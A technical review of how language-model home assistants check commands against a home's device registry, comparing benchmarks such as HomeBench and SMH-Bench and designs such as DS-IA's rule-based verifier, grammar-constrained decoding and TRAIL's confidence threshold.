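Home Assistant users have run into the last of these problems. In *LLM Static Context*, a thread on its forum, one user asked for the living-room light to be 20% brighter, but it did not brighten. The prompt listed entities and their rooms but not their brightness, so the model could not work out the new level. Another user explained that the model must fetch current values with a separate tool. Keeping current values out of the prompt saves time, because the model can reuse its earlier processing of any text that hasn't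 changed.

A comment in an older version of Home Assistant's code justifies leaving state out of the prompt on the ground that "actions don't care about the current state". That is true of "set the light to 50%" but not of "20% brighter" or "2 degrees cooler", which depend on the current setting.

### When retrieval picks the wrong rooms

A HomeBench request involves at most ten devices, so most of the prompt is irrelevant to it. To retrieve only the relevant rooms, Li and colleagues split the description of the home by room. They then used Qwen2.5 to convert each room's description and the request into embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning. They kept at least three rooms, choosing those whose embeddings were most similar to the request's.

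The retrieved text contained no useful state for 74% of single-device requests and no useful function for 76%. For requests involving several devices, it contained no useful state in 46% of cases and only part of the necessary state in another 47%, so it contained all the necessary state in about 7%.

Three rooms picked at random from a home's twelve would include the right one 25% of the time, so the method's 26% is hardly better than chance. Its rate may be higher on valid requests, because Li and colleagues count valid and invalid requests together here, and no room holds useful state for a device that doesn't exist.

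The printed examples show why Qwen2.5 then did worse on valid requests and better on invalid ones. When the retrieved text contained nothing useful, the model answered `error_input` to a request to set the balcony light to 50, although the home had that light. It gave the same answer to a request to pause a living-room media player, and this counted as correct because the home had no such player. For a mixed instruction with five parts, it refused all five, including the three the home could carry out.

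A model that lacks context can therefore appear safer. A program that refused every part of every request would be right on all 6,862 wholly invalid requests in HomeBench's test set and score 39.5% overall on exact match. That is higher than the 30.0% Qwen2.5-7B scored when its prompt described the whole home and included four examples.

Testers can record whether the prompt listed the device that a request needed. If it didn't, the model may have refused only because the device was missing, so the refusal isn't evidence of good judgement. A live system can make a similar check. If the model refuses a request about the balcony but the registry lists a balcony light, software can add that entry to the prompt and query the model again.

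Li and colleagues suggest training a specialised retrieval model, but ordinary code may be enough for requests like theirs, which name the room. It could find the room by matching the words in the request against room names and aliases.

### The whole home or live queries

*SMH-Bench*, published in June 2026, compares the other two methods on 1,100 tasks with 13 models. Half the tasks take place in small homes with about six devices on average, and 30% in homes with about 35. The remaining 20% all take place in one large home with 31 rooms and 135 devices.

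In one condition, the prompt contains the current values, operations and ranges of every device, and the model has to answer in a fixed JSON format in one attempt. The paper's main text calls this a summary of the home, though its appendix describes the full state. In the other condition, the agent starts with a list of rooms and devices and has to use tools for everything else. The simulator compares the home before and after each control task, and fails any run that changed an unrelated device. These are success rates in percent:

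| Model | All homes, whole state | All homes, queries | Small homes, whole state | Small homes, queries | Large home, whole state | Large home, queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 83.5 | 85.2 | 88.9 | 90.2 | 76.8 | 78.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 76.7 | 84.1 | 82.2 | 88.0 | 68.6 | 78.6 |
| GPT-5.4 | 80.9 | 79.6 | 85.6 | 85.1 | 74.5 | 70.9 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 69.5 | 75.5 | 79.8 | 85.6 | 53.6 | 57.7 |
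| Qwen3.5-9B | 49.2 | 64.3 | 59.8 | 70.0 | 33.6 | 53.2 |

Eleven of the 13 models did better with queries than with the whole state. GPT-5.4 lost 1.3 points, but each overall score has a margin of error of about 2.5 points, so this could be chance. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gained 7.4 points, which is more than the margin of error, but 58 of its failures with the whole state were failed requests to the model or replies that the software could not parse. Leaving those out raises its whole-state score to about 81% and cuts the gain to about 3 points.

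The prompt with the whole state already contained the facts that an agent could look up, so extra information cannot explain the gains. One likely cause is feedback, since an agent with tools saw whether each command had worked and could correct one that the simulator rejected. Looking things up also seems to replace some reasoning, because switching off DeepSeek-V3.2's reasoning mode lowered its score by 18.3 points with the whole state in the prompt but by 7.3 with queries.

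Queries helped most with vague requests, such as a complaint that "the dining room feels like a steamer". Sonnet 4.6's score on these rose from 61% to 91%, which accounts for more than half of its overall gain. On automations, GPT-5.4's score fell from 65% to 49%, and in 44 cases it failed to write the conditions that should trigger the rule.

Home size made little difference to commands for a single device. With the whole state in its prompt, Gemini 3.1 Pro carried out 96% of these commands in small homes and 93% in the large one. On requests involving several devices, such as dimming every light that is above 80% brightness, its success rate fell from 94% to 66%. All the large-home tasks use the same home, so some of the drop may be due to that home's peculiarities.

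Live queries did not solve this problem, and for DeepSeek-V3.2 they made it worse. In the large home, it completed 32% of multi-device requests when given the whole state, but only 14% when using queries. This may be because queries add to the number of calls an agent has to make. In one printed example, turning on four kitchen lights and setting them to 70% took five queries and eight control calls. In a failed task with a limit of ten calls, an agent used six to inspect devices one at a time and had adjusted only one light when it ran out. Making too many calls accounted for 29% of DeepSeek-V3.2's failures with queries. A tool that returned the state of a whole room, or set several lights at once, would reduce the number of calls.

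The other common errors differed by model and by method:

- **Required changes missing at the end of the run.** With queries, this was the largest group for GPT-5.4 (58% of its errors) and DeepSeek-V3.2 (43%).
- **Missing arguments.** These made up 40% of Sonnet 4.6's errors with queries. In one case, an agent read that a water heater's `start_heating` operation needs a mode, a quantity and a temperature, then supplied only the mode. The simulator rejected the call, so the heater stayed off.
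- **Acting when the model should have asked, or asking when it should have acted.** With the whole state, Sonnet 4.6 acted too soon 46 times, while GPT-5.4 asked an unnecessary question 60 times.
- **Wrong argument names.** DeepSeek-V3.2 made 73 of these errors with the whole state. The prompt may have contributed, because its worked example calls an argument `temperature` where the registry calls it `target_temperature`. Still, none of the other three models in the error analysis made this mistake.

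Average token use was higher for 11 models when they queried the state than when the prompt contained all of it. It rose from 1,200 to 3,400 for Sonnet 4.6, from 1,800 to 3,500 for GPT-5.4 and from 1,400 to 12,900 for DeepSeek-V3.2. It fell from 6,000 to 3,400 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. These figures probably count only the tokens the models wrote. The average task involves a home with about 40 devices, and HomeBench needs more than 3,000 tokens to describe 47, so a prompt containing the whole state could hardly fit into 1,200. If so, the figures leave out most of the tokens used when the whole state is in the prompt.

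For a home with dozens of devices, a sensible arrangement is to put the device names and rooms in the prompt and let the model query current values, preferably one room at a time. The rule-based verifier's lookups use no tokens, so it can read the full registry and the latest values regardless of how the model gets its information.

### How a robot builds its scene graph

A robot usually has no registry of the cups and chairs around it, so it has to build its record from what its sensors detect. Oloo, Altaweel and colleagues (2026), in *Robot Planning and Situation Handling with Active Perception*, do this in five steps:

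1. The robot explores with a camera that records colour and depth. The depth is the distance to each visible point, and the robot's own position turns that distance into a location in the room.
2. Software merges the points from all the views into one three-dimensional map, called a point cloud.
3. A segmentation program divides the cloud into separate objects.
4. For each object, the software stores an identifier, the position of its centre, a box that encloses it, and an embedding that allows a match with words such as "cup".
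5. The software compares the objects in pairs. It records "cup on table" if the cup's centre is above the table's surface and within a set distance of it, "cup inside cupboard" if the cup's box fits within the cupboard's volume, and "cup near plate" if their centres are close enough.

After each action, the software updates the graph with the effects the action should have had. When the robot picks up a cup, for example, the software replaces "cup on table" with "robot holding cup". The software also corrects the graph if a later observation contradicts it.

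Every step can introduce errors. A cup hidden behind a cereal box will be missing from the point cloud, and therefore from the graph. Segmentation can split one sofa into two objects, and a poor match can mislabel a bowl as a cup. If someone moves a cup while the robot is exploring, the merged map may show it in both the old and new locations.

The geometric rules can also give wrong results. A distance limit that suits cups can fail for a tall vase, whose centre is much higher above the table. If the software treats the box around a table as the table's volume, it counts a crate on the floor underneath as inside the table. If the robot's grip slips, the graph still shows it holding the cup until the next observation.

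If the record lists an object that isn't there, the verifier can approve a plan that the robot cannot carry out. It can also wrongly refuse a workable plan because the record omits an object. When a well-kept home registry lists no air conditioner, there probably isn't one, but a cup may be missing from a scene graph only because the robot hasn't looked in the right place. A developer can reduce false refusals by recording which places the robot has searched and treating the contents of all other places as unknown.

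Oloo and colleagues use a second look to correct recorded relations between objects. They ask a vision-language model, which answers questions about images, the same question in several wordings, such as whether the cup is on the table and whether it is resting on the table's surface, and they take the majority answer. If the answers disagree, or the model classifies the view as insufficient, the model suggests a direction and the robot moves and looks again. Agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because all the answers come from the same image and a misleading angle can affect them all.

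The procedure also does little for objects the robot missed, since Oloo and colleagues assume that the robot can detect the ones that matter. If the answers still disagree when the robot reaches its limit on views, the procedure returns the latest majority answer. Returning "unknown" instead would let the robot stop and ask a person.

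## Checking a command against the snapshot before it runs

A lookup alone cannot catch forced grounding, so DS-IA (Jin and colleagues, March 2026) checks at two points. In Stage 1, a language model compares the request with the snapshot. In Stage 2, a model drafts the commands and a rule-based verifier tests each one.

### Screening the request

The Stage 1 prompt contains the request and a text version of the snapshot. For each operation in the request, the model must check whether the room exists, whether the device exists in that room, and whether the device supports the action. The model replies in JSON, with a `valid` flag and a reason for each operation, and an `all_valid` flag for the whole request.

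Suppose someone in the example home says, "Dim the balcony light to 50%, turn on the bedroom AC and switch on the living-room light." A correct reply would look roughly like this:

```
{
  "operations": [
    {"operation": "dim balcony light to 50%", "valid": true,
     "reason": "the balcony has a light with a brightness setting"},
    {"operation": "turn on bedroom AC", "valid": false,
     "reason": "the snapshot contains no bedroom"},
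    {"operation": "switch on living-room light", "valid": true,
     "reason": "the living room has a light"}
  ],
  "all_valid": false
}
```

DS-IA uses this reply to label the request valid, invalid or mixed. If no part of the request is possible, DS-IA stops and sends the user the message "Operation rejected: No valid device." The request above is mixed, so DS-IA passes it to Stage 2 with the reasons.

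The printed Stage 1 prompt includes the state of each device but not the list of functions, so the model has to infer what a device can do from the values shown. This is easy for brightness but harder for an action such as sending a vacuum robot back to its charger, which may not correspond to any adjustable value. A developer copying this design should add the registry's operations to the prompt.

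### Testing room, device and capability

The Stage 2 prompt contains the state of the home, the functions and the request. For each command a = ⟨r, d, f, p⟩ that the model drafts, the verifier runs three tests in order:

- V_R(a) = 1 if the home has a room r, and 0 otherwise.
- V_D(a) = 1 if room r contains device d, and 0 otherwise.
- V_C(a) = 1 if device d supports function f, and 0 otherwise.

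The verifier accepts the command only if all three equal 1:

accept(a) = V_R(a) ∧ V_D(a) ∧ V_C(a)

where ∧ means "and". The whole procedure has four steps:

1. Run Stage 1. If the request is invalid, return an empty list of commands and the rejection message.
2. Otherwise, have the model draft the commands.
3. Test each command. Keep it if it passes. If it fails, put an error marker in its place and add the device's name to a set of failures.
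4. Return the list with a message. If the set is empty, the message is "Success." Otherwise it is "Executed valid actions. Failed:" followed by the names in the set.

For the example request, the tests would go as follows:

| Drafted command | Room | Device | Capability | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `balcony.light.set_brightness(50)` | Pass | Pass | Pass | Keep |
| `bedroom.AC.turn_on()` | Fail | – | – | Error marker |
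| `living_room.light.turn_on()` | Pass | Pass | Pass | Keep |

The balcony light dims, the living-room light comes on, and the user gets the message "Executed valid actions. Failed: AC".

That message is too short to be reliable. If the user had asked for a bedroom light instead of an air conditioner, it would have read "Failed: light" just after two lights had responded correctly. One of Jin and colleagues' examples has a better message, explaining that the kitchen dehumidifier was not found. The algorithm as printed cannot produce that message because it stores only the device's name. If it stored the whole rejected command and the test that command failed, it could produce a message such as "I dimmed the balcony light to 50% and switched on the living-room light. I couldn't find a bedroom, so I didn't turn on an air conditioner."

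The Stage 2 prompt tells the model to write `error_input` itself when a device doesn't exist. This marker has no device name, so code that skipped it would leave the set of failures empty and wrongly report "Success." If every drafted command fails, the message still begins "Executed valid actions" although no action was executed.

### When to carry out only part of a request

DS-IA always carries out the parts of a mixed instruction that pass the check. This suits HomeBench, where most parts are unrelated. Refusing a six-part instruction because the home's study has no dehumidifier would leave undone five things the home can do.

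People also make requests whose parts depend on each other. Someone outside in the evening might say, "Turn off the balcony light and turn on the garden one instead." If the home has no garden light, DS-IA still turns off the balcony light, leaving the person without light.

The system could avoid this because the verifier tests every command before the list is returned, and so detects the missing garden light while the balcony light is still on. The system could then hold back the whole list and ask the user. To do this only when necessary, it would need a record of which parts of the request depend on each other, which Stage 1 could supply in an extra field of its JSON reply. Jin and colleagues did not test this. A model would sometimes misjudge the dependency, but an unnecessary question is usually a smaller problem than a half-completed swap.

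### The missing test of the parameter

The formula tests only three of a command's four parts, omitting p. `balcony.light.set_brightness(150)` therefore passes because the balcony has a light with a brightness function, even though 150 is out of range. DS-IA's scores could not have shown this gap, because HomeBench has no requests for out-of-range values. HomeBench's prompt does list the ranges and options that a fourth test needs.

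The simulator in *SMH-Bench* does have such a test. Each operation's declaration gives the names and types of its arguments, their range and precision, and any list of options. For example, a floor-standing air conditioner takes a target temperature from 18 to 30 in steps of one degree, and one of five modes. The device's stored values have the same kind of declaration.

*SmartIntent* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a building-automation system that applies a similar check before it sends commands to simulated devices. The prompt lists each device's supported actions, numeric ranges and permitted options. The model must return a JSON object with a message for the user, a list of commands and a flag for whether it needs clarification. Code then checks the object's structure and each command's device, action and parameters. If a check fails, the system blocks the output, corrects it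 or asks the user.

In the notation above, the fourth test is

V_P(a) = 1 if p contains every required argument and no undeclared one, and each value has the declared type and lies within the declared range or list of options

and the verifier accepts a command only if V_R, V_D, V_C and V_P all equal 1. With a registry in the format shown earlier, the test takes about 20 lines of Python:

```
ACCEPTED = {"int": (int,), "float": (int, float),
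            "str": (str,), "bool": (bool,)}

def check_arguments(declared, given):
    for name in given:
        if name not in declared:
            return f"unknown argument: {name}"
    for name, rule in declared.items():
        if name not in given:
            if rule.get("required", True):
                return f"missing argument: {name}"
            continue
        value = given[name]
        if type(value) not in ACCEPTED[rule["type"]]:
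            return f"{name} has the wrong type"
        if "range" in rule:
            low, high = rule["range"]
            if not low <= value <= high:
                return f"{name} must be from {low} to {high}"
        if "options" in rule and value not in rule["options"]:
            return f"{name} must be one of {rule['options']}"
    return None
```

For the balcony light, `declared` is the entry for `set_brightness` and `given` is `{"brightness": 150}`. The function returns "brightness must be from 0 to 100", which the program can pass on to the user. The function returns `None` if there is no error.

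The type test above is strict because Python counts `True` as a kind of integer, so a looser test would accept a brightness of `True`. The range test requires the value to be inside the range because Python's JSON reader accepts `NaN`, a special value meaning "not a number". `NaN` is neither below 0 nor above 100, so a test that only rejected values meeting one of those conditions would let it through.

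Wu and colleagues also check that the parts of an output agree. They treat an output as invalid if the model sets the clarification flag but still includes a command.

#### When the registry lacks the answer

Some manufacturers don't publish the range of every setting, so a verifier may have to rely on a list that is incomplete or partly guessed. *Look Before You Leap* (2026) covers a similar problem with shell commands, the typed instructions that control a computer. The test set had 9,930 commands, 1,986 of them valid. Exact checks, such as whether the shell can parse the command and whether the program is installed, caught half the invalid commands and rejected no valid ones. Also checking each command's options against automatically extracted lists caught 95.8% of the invalid commands but flagged 10% of the valid ones.

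Four fifths of the commands in that test were invalid, so the false alarms look less troublesome than they would be in use. If only one command in twenty were invalid, a check with the same error rates would raise about two false alarms for every correct one. The recommended design therefore blocks a command only when an exact check fails, and treats a suspicious option as a warning. If the checker has no list of options for a program, it lets the command through. A home verifier can follow the same policy by blocking values outside a declared range and asking the user about values outside a guessed range.

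#### How often outputs pass

Wu and colleagues measured how often small models produce output that satisfies all these rules. They used two sets of 50 requests in Chinese, one with short descriptions of the home and one with longer descriptions. The original Qwen3.5-4B gave valid output about 83% of the time on the first set and about 86% on the second. After they trained it for the task, the rates were 98% and 96%.

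These rates measure whether the output was valid, not whether it was accurate. On a separate test of 2,000 requests in Chinese, English and French, the trained model met the test's standard for actions and parameters 85% of the time, and another language model judged that the trained model had understood 75% of the requests. The gap was wider for Phi-4-mini, a small Microsoft model, which produced valid output for 97% of the requests with long descriptions but understood only 34% of the requests in the larger test. An empty list of commands also counts as valid, so a model that issued no commands could score 100% for validity.

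The figures also don't show how well the parameter test handles a request for an impossible value like "150%". The tests include requests for absent devices and requests unrelated to the home, but have no category for impossible values.

### Refusing, clipping to the limit or asking

The four tests reject two of the three Qwen2.5 outputs for "set the balcony light to 150%", those with values of 150 and 120, but accept the 7B model's 100. That model had already clipped the value, meaning it had replaced 150 with the nearest permitted value. A verifier that receives only the command cannot detect that the user asked for 150.

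To catch this, a program has to read the number in the request. TRAIL, the system that Masood and colleagues built, does this in ordinary code, so the model cannot change 150 to an acceptable value. The number then fails the range check, and TRAIL refuses the request. For a relative request such as "2 degrees cooler", the code subtracts 2 from the current 21°C. A request for 10 degrees cooler would give 11°C, which is below the thermostat's minimum of 16°C, so TRAIL would refuse that too.

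A developer who keeps using a model that writes commands can add a similar comparison. If the request states a number for a device and the command contains a different one, the program should hold the command. This check works only for plain numbers. Relative changes need the arithmetic, and phrases such as "half brightness" need their own rule.

Once the program has found an impossible value, it can refuse, clip or ask. Which is best depends on the setting:

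| Response | "Set the balcony light to 150%" | "Set the thermostat to 72" |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse | The light stays at 80. The user hears that the maximum is 100. | The thermostat stays at 21°C. The user hears that the range is 16 to 30°C. |
| Clip | The light goes to 100, which may be what the user wanted. | The thermostat goes to 30°C, although the user probably meant 72°F, about 22°C. |
| Ask | "The maximum is 100%. Shall I set that?" | "Do you mean 72°F, about 22°C?" |

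Clipping is quick and often right for lights, but with the thermostat it makes the room hot, and the user may not find out why for some time. Even when clipping seems harmless, the assistant should tell the user that it did not do exactly what they asked.

*LocalIntent* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives a rule for choosing between refusing and asking. The system refuses if no supported command could do what the person asked, and it asks a question if such a command exists but some information is missing. Under this rule, it should refuse a request for 150% brightness, because every permitted brightness would change the request. "Set the balcony light brighter" is only missing a value, so the system should ask for one. A refusal that states the limit and offers the nearest permitted value gives the user most of the benefit of both refusing and asking.

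A fourth response, which Home Assistant uses, is to send the error back to the model and let it try again. If the error is "brightness must be from 0 to 100", the model is likely to answer with 100, so the system ends up clipping even though nobody chose that policy. Retrying has worse consequences when the device is absent. If the error is that the home has no bedroom, the model may try the living-room thermostat next, and the verifier will accept this forced grounding, whereas the original command to an invented device was harmless.

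To guard against this, Liu and colleagues allow only one retry, and the new output must keep the same device and action unless the error specifically calls for replacing them. It must also keep the same type of response, so a refusal cannot turn into a command. With these limits, retrying added little overall in tests with four models of 2 to 9 billion parameters. Retries seem best suited to errors that can be fixed without changing the target, such as a missing argument.

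### DS-IA's results on HomeBench

Jin and colleagues tested DS-IA with Qwen2.5-7B on 2,500 HomeBench requests. They compared it with the same model given four examples, and with SAGE, an earlier agent that calls tools in a loop to query and control devices. The table gives exact-match scores in percent and includes GPT-4o's scores from Li and colleagues.

| Request | Qwen2.5-7B, four examples | SAGE | DS-IA | GPT-4o, four examples |
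|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valid, one device | 66.96 | 48.63 | 50.40 | 74.25 |
| Invalid, one device | 14.07 | 29.84 | 87.04 | 87.10 |
| Valid, several devices | 37.55 | 9.09 | 50.00 | 45.71 |
| Invalid, several devices | 0.00 | 0.00 | 38.46 | 61.86 |
| Mixed | 0.49 | 1.77 | 24.49 | 23.35 |
| All, as printed | 29.98 | 1.77 | 58.56 | 66.85 |

With DS-IA, a 7-billion-parameter model refused impossible single requests as often as GPT-4o did and performed about as well on mixed instructions, though it still made at least one mistake on three quarters of the mixed instructions. Its success rate on valid single requests fell from 66.96% to 50.40%, so about one in four of the requests that used to work no longer did. Jin and colleagues call the loss slight. But over half of HomeBench's single-device requests are impossible, while people mostly ask for things their home can do, so the loss would matter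 more in a real home than it does in the overall score.

The comparison is too rough to justify two decimal places. Jin and colleagues' figures for the plain model, including the F1 scores, all match those Li and colleagues published for the full test set of 17,366 requests. A new run on 2,500 requests would not reproduce every figure, so Jin and colleagues apparently copied them. The two systems therefore answered different sets of requests, perhaps with different prompts. Some categories are also very small. A sample of 2,500 in HomeBench's proportions would contain about 14 wholly invalid requests for several devices, and 38.46% is five out of 13.

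#### An error in SAGE's overall score

SAGE's overall score in the table cannot be right. It scored 48.63% on valid single requests and 29.84% on invalid ones, and these two groups make up three quarters of the test. Weighting each category's score by the number of requests in HomeBench's test set gives

(6,187 × 48.63 + 6,765 × 29.84 + 245 × 9.09 + 97 × 0 + 4,072 × 1.77) / 17,366 ≈ 29.5

The same calculation for DS-IA gives 58.5, very close to the printed 58.56, so the method is sound. The printed 1.77% for SAGE equals its score on mixed instructions, so somebody probably copied it into the wrong column.

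SAGE's true overall score is about the same as the plain model's 29.98%, and DS-IA's is about twice SAGE's, not 33 times. Jin and colleagues attribute the reported 1.77% to SAGE searching for absent devices until it substitutes another or runs out of room in its prompt. That may well happen with mixed instructions, but SAGE's overall score did not collapse.

#### Why fewer valid requests succeeded

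Jin and colleagues don't break down the failures on valid requests, so it is unclear how many were false refusals. Stage 1 may have misread the snapshot and rejected a possible request, or the verifier may have rejected a correct command over a small difference in names. A change in the prompt may also have caused failures. Jin and colleagues describe their prompts as a move away from worked examples. Using the same model, Qwen2.5-7B, Li and colleagues found that a single example raised success on valid single requests from 30.40% to 73.35%. If DS-IA ran without any examples, their absence could account for the whole drop.

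A developer can separate these causes with little effort. The verifier should accept every correct command in the answer key, so running those commands through it shows whether the lookup itself causes false refusals. This test could reveal mismatches like the one in an example from Li and colleagues, where the state lists a `guest_room` but the expected command names a `guest_bedroom`. Recording which stage rejected each valid request would then show how many refusals come from Stage 1.

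#### Most of the gain did not come from Stage 1

Jin and colleagues credit Stage 1, which they call a semantic firewall, with raising refusals from 14.07% to 87.04%. They also tested the system with and without Stage 1 on 1,000 requests. The full system refused 88.69% of the invalid single requests, and the system without Stage 1 still refused 83.29%.

These percentages fit 345 and 324 out of 389 requests, so Stage 1 added about 21 refusals. More than nine tenths of the improvement over the plain model's 14.07% was present without Stage 1.

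The rest most likely comes from the verifier. Jin and colleagues don't state outright that the verifier stayed in place during the ablation, but they call the variant the system without Stage 1, and the verifier belongs to Stage 2. The score also suggests that it stayed, because without a verifier, Qwen2.5-7B refused 14.07% of these requests when given four examples and none when given no examples. A verifier replaces each command to an absent device with an error marker, which is the answer HomeBench expects. Differences in the prompt or the sample may also have contributed, and only a run with the verifier switched off would show how much.

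The number of requests that reached Stage 2 supports this conclusion. In the full system, Stage 1 stopped 181 of the 1,000 requests, fewer than half of those it was meant to stop. Since the system correctly refused about 345 invalid single requests, Stage 2 must have made at least about 164 of those refusals.

Most of the plain model's failures were probably commands to devices or functions that did not exist. Jin and colleagues instead attribute its 14.07% to forced grounding, but the ablation also casts doubt on that explanation. If the model had mostly been substituting real devices, the verifier would have accepted its commands, and the system without Stage 1 could hardly have reached 83%.

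In the Home Assistant tests by Kasnesis and colleagues, by contrast, most of the wrong commands named a real device. The wording of the requests probably explains the difference. HomeBench's requests name the room and the device, so a model that simply copies them produces a name that fails the lookup. How much a verifier helps therefore depends on how people phrase their requests, and HomeBench's phrasing suits a verifier unusually well.

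#### What Stage 1 can add

Even on HomeBench, the verifier misses some wrong commands. One request was to set the dehumidifiers in the store room to 0. The store room had none, but SAGE sent `study_room.dehumidifiers.set_intensity(0)`. That command would pass all three of DS-IA's tests, as well as a test of the parameter, because the study room has a dehumidifier and 0 is a normal setting. DS-IA avoided the error because Stage 1 compared the words "store room" with the snapshot.

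Stage 1 offers less protection for a mixed instruction. It passes its reasons to the model that drafts the commands, but the model may not follow them. Even with the information that the example home has no bedroom, the model could output `living_room.thermostat.set_temperature(24)`, and the verifier would accept it.

Code could close part of this gap if Stage 1 recorded the room and device for each operation in separate fields. The program could then reject any drafted command that doesn't match an operation Stage 1 marked as valid. The example request has two such operations, one for each light, so the program would reject a thermostat command. This check depends on Stage 1 interpreting the request correctly, but in the ablation Stage 1 let through at least 208 of the 389 invalid single requests.

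## Choosing from listed commands, or training the model to refuse

A rule-based verifier checks commands after a model writes them. A developer can also act earlier, by limiting the model to commands built from the home's registry or by training it to refuse impossible requests. Masood and colleagues compared their system, TRAIL, which combines a list of options with training, with a model that had only the training.

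### Masking what the grammar doesn't allow

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, the model scores every token in its vocabulary, and software converts the scores to probabilities and picks a token. Before software picks a token, constrained decoding sets the score of any token that would break a given grammar to minus infinity, which gives that token zero probability (*XGrammar-2*, 2026).

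A grammar is a set of rules for valid output. For the example home it could look like this:

```
answer   → command | "error_input"
command  → "balcony.light." light_op
         | "living_room.light." light_op
         | "living_room.thermostat.set_temperature(" 16–30 ")"
         | "front_door.lock." ("lock()" | "unlock()")
light_op → "turn_on()" | "turn_off()"
         | "set_brightness(" 0–100 ")"
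```

After the model writes `balcony.`, the grammar allows only `light.`, so the model cannot write `balcony.AC`. Software can generate the grammar from the registry and update it whenever the owner adds a device. *Mitigating Errors in LLM-Generated Web API Invocations* (2026), which applies the technique to calls to web services, reports that the model and its prompt can stay as they are.

The method is several years old. The survey *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* (2026) describes Synchromesh, which enforces rules about names and types as well as syntax. It also describes the later programs Outlines and XGrammar, which made masking much faster. Speed is now a minor concern. *Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding via Parser Stack Classification* (Li, Dong and colleagues, 2026) reports that models using its masks generate text almost as fast as models without masks.

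However, *Constraint Tax in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) warns that a mask built from a grammar that covers only the final answer may also block the tokens that begin a tool call. An agent that needs the thermostat's current setting would then be unable to look it up.

The finished command will fit the grammar but, as *Decode-Time Grammars* (2026) points out, may still be wrong. Suppose someone asks for the balcony light at 150%, and the model writes numbers one digit at a time. After it writes 1 and 5, a third digit would take the number above 100, so the mask allows only the closing bracket, and the command sets the light to 15%. Parsing the number from the request before generation avoids the problem.

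### Why the options must include "none"

A mask would stop the 7B model from writing the harmless `bedroom.AC.on()`, but the model would still have to write something. With made-up probabilities for the first word of the command, the effect is as follows:

| First word | Before masking | Mask without a refusal | Mask that allows `error_input` |
|---|---|---|---|
| `bedroom` | 80% | 0% | 0% |
| `error_input` | 10% | 0% | 50% |
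| `living_room` | 8% | 80% | 40% |
| `balcony` | 1% | 10% | 5% |
| `front_door` | 1% | 10% | 5% |

Software rescales the remaining probabilities to add up to 100%. Without a way to refuse, the living room rises from 8% to 80%, so the model will probably command the thermostat there. The mask has turned an invented command into forced grounding, which a lookup can't detect. Allowing `error_input` helps, but in this example the model would refuse only half the time, because the mask distributes the probability of "bedroom" among the other words in proportion to their existing probabilities.

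A developer could use the probability that the mask removes as a warning. If the mask removes 80% of the probability at the room's name, the model would probably have named a room that doesn't exist, and the program can refuse the command or ask the user to clarify.

Kasnesis and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from their Home Assistant tests, where most of the wrong commands named a real device. A grammar that allows only valid names would not have blocked those commands. The other wrong commands contained invented names, and the grammar would have forced the model to use real ones instead, unless it could still return an empty list of actions.

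Decision models, which return a probability for each option on a list and write no text, have the same problem. Munot (2026), in *When Multiple Choices Are Correct*, gave three of these models lists that contained no correct option. On a tool-selection test, their average confidence in the wrong tools they picked was between 0.74 and 0.80, so a confidence threshold alone would have stopped few of these mistakes.

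Munot then added "none of the above" to some of the lists. The three models chose it 93% to 100% of the time when the other options were random, and 79% to 88% of the time when the other options were passages that resembled a correct answer. On a legal test, where the options were articles of a human-rights convention and the case violated none of them, they chose it only 7% to 37% of the time. In a home with one thermostat and no swimming-pool heater, an assistant is therefore likely to refuse a request for a pool heater more reliably than a request for a second thermostat.

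A "none" option can also cause false refusals. *Investigating Length Bias and Robustness in LVLMs for Multiple-Choice Question Answering* (2026) added one to questions about bird photographs, where the correct answer was already listed. The accuracy of InternVL2.5-8B, a model that reads images, fell from 61.4% to 55.7%. Another such model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, made the opposite error, choosing "none" in only 3.2% of cases when it was the right answer. Developers should measure both errors for the model they plan to use.

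The order of the list may matter too. When Munot moved the correct tool from first to tenth place in a list ending with "None", the accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna Decisions fell from 80% to 67%, while that of TypeSafe AI's Jev rose slightly.

### How TRAIL chooses a command

TRAIL uses JevK5, an open decision model based on Qwen3.5-4B, which Masood and colleagues trained further on home commands. It arranges the registry as a tree in which each room branches into its devices and each device into its operations. It then handles a request in five steps:

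1. Split the request into single commands.
2. Choose a room from the registry, with "none" as an extra option.
3. Choose a device in that room, again with "none". Devices that serve the whole home, such as a vacuum robot, appear under every room.
4. Choose an operation of that device, with "none" once more.
5. Multiply the three probabilities. If the product is below 0.27, output `error_input`. Otherwise, find the parameter.

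The product is

c = p(room) × p(device | room) × p(operation | room, device)

where the bar means "given the choices already made". Two made-up cases show how the threshold works. The home has no living-room fan.

| Choice | "Dim the balcony light to 50%" | "Turn on the living-room fan" |
|---|---|---|
| Room | Balcony, 0.9 | Living room, 0.7 |
| Device | Light, 0.8 | Thermostat, 0.5 |
| Operation | `set_brightness`, 0.9 | `set_temperature`, 0.7 |
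| Product | 0.648: accept | 0.245: refuse |

In the fan request, the thermostat could still be the most likely device, with "none" at 0.45 and the light at 0.05. A program that picked the most likely option at each step would change the temperature. TRAIL refuses because it adds up the uncertainty from all three steps.

This works only because Masood and colleagues don't rescale the probabilities after setting "none" aside. Rescaling would raise the thermostat's probability from 0.5 to 0.5/0.55, or about 0.91. The product would then be about 0.45, and TRAIL would accept the command.

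TRAIL follows the best real option even when "none" scores higher, so that one uncertain step doesn't decide the outcome. It can therefore still act in such cases. For example, if the room scores 0.95, the device 0.4 and the operation 0.95, the product is 0.361, which passes even if "none" scored 0.6 at the device step.

The threshold is also low for controlling anything dangerous. Masood and colleagues set it using a separate group of requests, and it corresponds to a probability of about 0.65 at each step. If the probabilities were accurate, a command that barely passed would be wrong nearly three times out of four. A developer could keep a low threshold for lamps and use a much higher one for locks and ovens.

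The product also does not detect every ambiguous request. If someone says "turn off the light" and the model divides its probability evenly between two rooms, the product can be as high as 0.5. TRAIL refused this request in the example home, presumably because the model also gave "none" a large share of the probability. A home system that needs to resolve ambiguity reliably should ask the user.

#### Fewer options at each step

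A home with R rooms, D devices per room and O operations per device has R × D × O possible commands. TRAIL chooses from only R + D + O options, because choosing a room rules out the devices in every other room, and choosing a device rules out the operations of every other device. With 12 rooms, four devices per room and three operations per device, that means 19 options, plus a "none" option for each of the three choices, instead of 144 commands. HomeBench's homes are similar in size, with about 140 commands each.

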